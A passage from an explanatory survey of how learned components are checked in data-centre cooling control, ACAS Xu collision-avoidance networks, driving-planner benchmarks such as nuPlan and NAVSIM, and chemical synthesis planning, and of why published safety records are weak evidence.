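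Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below the historical level when the system took control, and about 30% below it nine months later. They had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings for safety, which reduced the savings. An earlier version, which only advised the operators, had saved about 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), but that figure may not be comparable with the later ones. Because the savings are measured against past performance, other changes in the buildings could explain part of them.

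The post doesn't give the figures that would best show how well the checks work, such as how often the local system rejected an action or an operator took over. A Google research paper, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), provides related evidence. Its planner learned a model from data and safely regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours. This shows that such control is possible, but a few hours are too short to show how it performs during a heat wave or after a pump breaks.

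### Aircraft collision avoidance

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a newer family of systems for the same purpose. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the developers of ACAS X treat collision avoidance as a POMDP. They build a probability model of an encounter and use a computer to work out the best advice for each situation in advance, balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, this produces a table of more than two gigabytes listing the advice for each combination of sensor readings.

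The optimisation takes place once, on the ground, and during a flight the system only looks up the advice in the finished table. Engineers can therefore test the table for as long as they like. Errors in the probability model can still affect the table, because it contains the advice that scored best under that model.

The two-gigabyte table is large for the computers on a small aircraft, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it more compactly. The best-known version uses 45 networks, each for a particular combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: no conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

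The network here has a narrower job than in the simulated collision-avoidance task, where ConstrainedZero learned to estimate failure probabilities. It only copies a finished table, so engineers can compare its output with the correct entry. However, it could produce strange outputs for inputs that fall between the table's entries. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, while *formal verification* proves a statement about every input in a region.

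A proof is possible because each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once we know which neurons output zero, each advisory's score is a linear function of the five inputs, and linear programming can check whether any input in the part of the region where those neurons output zero violates the statement. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, far too many to try. Most never occur, but the calculation can still be very slow. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) avoids this calculation by rounding the inputs to a grid and checking every grid point, which is feasible with only five inputs.

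A typical property to check might be that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checked the networks against ten desired properties and found violations as well as proofs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs that the network cannot give any wrong advisory in 125 regions of the input space and cannot give certain wrong advisories in another 52.

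These proofs assume that the sensor readings are correct, that the list of properties includes everything that matters, and that the advice that counts as correct is good advice. If the probability model assumes that other aircraft rarely turn sharply, proving that the network matches the table does not show that this assumption is correct.

Each proof also covers a single advisory, but a collision results from a series of them. An aircraft could receive reasonable advice at every moment and still make no progress because the advice keeps switching between left and right. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) therefore analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion, working backwards from unsafe states, and found that the early prototype's networks were unsafe. The result applies to these networks and not to the table, but it shows that proofs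 about single advisories do not guarantee a safe flight.

The US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring the version with 45 networks in 2018, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead proposes decision diagrams, which save memory by storing identical parts of a table only once. This kind of compression can leave every entry unchanged, so it can avoid the approximation errors that made verification necessary.

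### Driving benchmarks

In driving, an instructive result came from a planner with no learned parts. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) described this planner, PDM-Closed, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They built it for the nuPlan benchmark, which uses 1,300 hours of recorded traffic to set up 15-second simulations. PDM-Closed makes 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep a constant velocity, and scores it with a hand-written formula for safety, progress and comfort. If even the best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard.

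The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 simulations. The last column measures how closely the plan matches what the human driver did.

| Planner | Method | Driving, traffic reacts | Driving, traffic replayed | Match with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, sees only the route and its own motion | 54 | 50 | 86 |
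| IDM | One hand-written rule | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 15 proposals, simulated and scored | 92 | 93 | 42 |

The learned planner that best predicts what a human driver will do is one of the worst at driving. It learned from situations in which a human had kept the car in the right place, so its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road. The 2023 nuPlan challenge scored both prediction and driving. Dauner and colleagues won it after adding to their planner a network that adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The next plan always replaces that part before the simulated car acts on it, so the network could improve the prediction score without affecting safety.

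The benchmark favours PDM-Closed in two ways. The planner's hand-written formula closely resembles the one the benchmark uses for grading, so it optimises almost exactly what the test measures. The simulator also gives it the exact position of every car and pedestrian, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, is closer to that problem, because many of its entries see only camera images. The planner outputs a four-second trajectory, and the program simulates it against the recorded traffic. The score for a scene is

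NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

where NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, EP measures progress, TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time distance from others, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else right scores 0.92. If it gets too close to another car it scores 0.50, and if it causes a collision with another vehicle it scores zero. People chose these weights, and a different choice would rank some planners differently.

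### Scorers that learn from the benchmark

A planner that takes only images as input can't calculate the NAVSIM score of its own proposals, because that requires the exact positions and future movements of the other cars. Several recent systems therefore learn to predict the score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains separate outputs of a network to predict the score's components, and combines the predictions with hand-set weights. The output for collisions is a learned risk estimate.

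In *Driving on Registers* (2026), a camera-based planner with a learned scorer outperforms the other camera-based methods compared on the benchmark and scores close to human drivers. Part of the gain comes from replacing another system's scorer with this one.

A high score shows that the network can predict from images how a trajectory will score on the benchmark. The training labels come from the same formula as the test results, so the scorer learns any errors caused by what the formula leaves out. For instance, the recorded traffic doesn't react to the planned trajectory, so cutting in front of a car can look dangerous when the other driver would have braked, or safe when the other driver would have sped up.

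NAVSIM v2 corrects some of this. It adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and it ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. It also scores each planner on follow-up scenes prepared in advance from different starting positions. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that the scenes that start nearest to where the planner's first trajectory ended count most. *SimWAM* (2026) reports that the traffic in these follow-up scenes reacts to the car in the hardest part of the benchmark.

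Even so, the planner doesn't drive continuously in NAVSIM. In Bench2Drive, another benchmark, it has to complete 220 routes in a simulator, where its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the two benchmarks to test whether a good NAVSIM score predicts good driving of this kind, which can't be assumed after the nuPlan results.

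None of these benchmarks measures how a car performs on public roads. Crash statistics from a fleet of automated cars would be more direct evidence about safety, but they also depend on sensors, maps, the streets where the cars drive and any remote human help. Unless the developer publishes how the planner chooses a trajectory, we can't tell from these statistics whether a learned risk estimate or a hand-written rule prevented crashes.

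### Why a good record is weak evidence

Companies and research groups choose which results to publish. If a synthesis planner's routes work for one target in five, its developers will still have two successes to report after about ten attempts. Readers can estimate the success rate only if the developers also report the failures, or choose the targets in advance and report the result for each one.

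Human review makes the planner look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20% of a planner's routes are faulty and a chemist catches nine out of ten of them. Then about 2% of the routes that reach the laboratory are faulty, about the same share as for a planner that makes a tenth as many mistakes and has no reviewer. If the company removed the chemist, the first planner's share would rise to 20%, and the company could foresee this only from a record of the rejected routes.

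The software also keeps changing. Savings from Google's cooling system rose from 12% to 30% as its training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Its networks in the ninth month were probably quite different from those in the first, so results from the early months are weak evidence of how safe the later version was. The same applies to ReTRACE, whose developers regularly retrain their own language model on results from users. They also train it on audit verdicts, so a higher pass rate may partly mean that the model has learned what the auditor accepts.

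Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. By the rule of three, a data centre that runs for nine months without a serious failure may still have a failure rate of up to four a year. For a type of crash that human drivers cause once in 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A fleet that covers ten million kilometres a month would need two and a half years, and the earlier kilometres may no longer count after a major software update.

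### Hand-set limits and learned estimates

| Case | Learned part | Check on the plan | Who set the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | Reaction proposals and feasibility filter | Building-block list, filter, chemist's review | Users choose the list, reaction data train the filter |
| Google's cooling | Predictions of energy use and temperature, confidence | Limits in the central system and again on site | Data-centre operators |
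| ACAS Xu with networks | Compressed copy of the table | Proofs about the networks before flight | Researchers who wrote the properties |
| PDM-Closed | None | Simulation and hand-written score | Dauner and colleagues, close to the benchmark's rules |
| Learned scorers on NAVSIM | Proposals and their scores | The learned score | The benchmark's rules, through the training labels |

A hand-set limit is easiest to trust when it applies to something the system can measure or control directly, such as the temperature setting of a cooling unit. The planner can't get past such a limit by finding a setting where the check is wrong. It can still choose settings that are dangerous in ways no limit covers, but adding a missing limit is usually easier than retraining a network. However, the people who set the limits have to leave a margin for conditions they can't foresee, and Google gave up some energy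 savings for this reason.

In driving, a rule such as "do not leave the road" is also easy to write, but checking it requires knowing where the road is. If a network estimates the edge of the road from camera images, its errors carry over into the check, so the hand-written rule is less independent of learned components than it looks. A planner that searches for the fastest permitted trajectory can exploit these errors. The nuPlan results don't show this problem because the simulator supplies the exact positions.

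Hand-written rules can catch only some of the errors in proposed chemical synthesis routes. Xie and colleagues sorted 497 of ReTRACE's failed routes by the most easily checked error in each. In 23% of them, carbon atoms appeared or vanished without any reagent to supply or remove them. A program that counts atoms could reject all of these, no matter how many routes the planner tries. But in 33%, no known mechanism leads from the starting materials to the product, and nobody has reduced that judgement to a short list of rules. Checking those routes requires a learned estimate, a chemist or an experiment.

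None of these studies compared hand-set limits with a learned risk estimate in the same planner, so they don't measure which is safer. The engineers' choices may also reflect what was possible in each field more than what worked best. Google's operators could write down safe settings because engineers had run cooling systems by fixed rules for decades, while a planner for new molecules has to evaluate reactions that nobody has tried.
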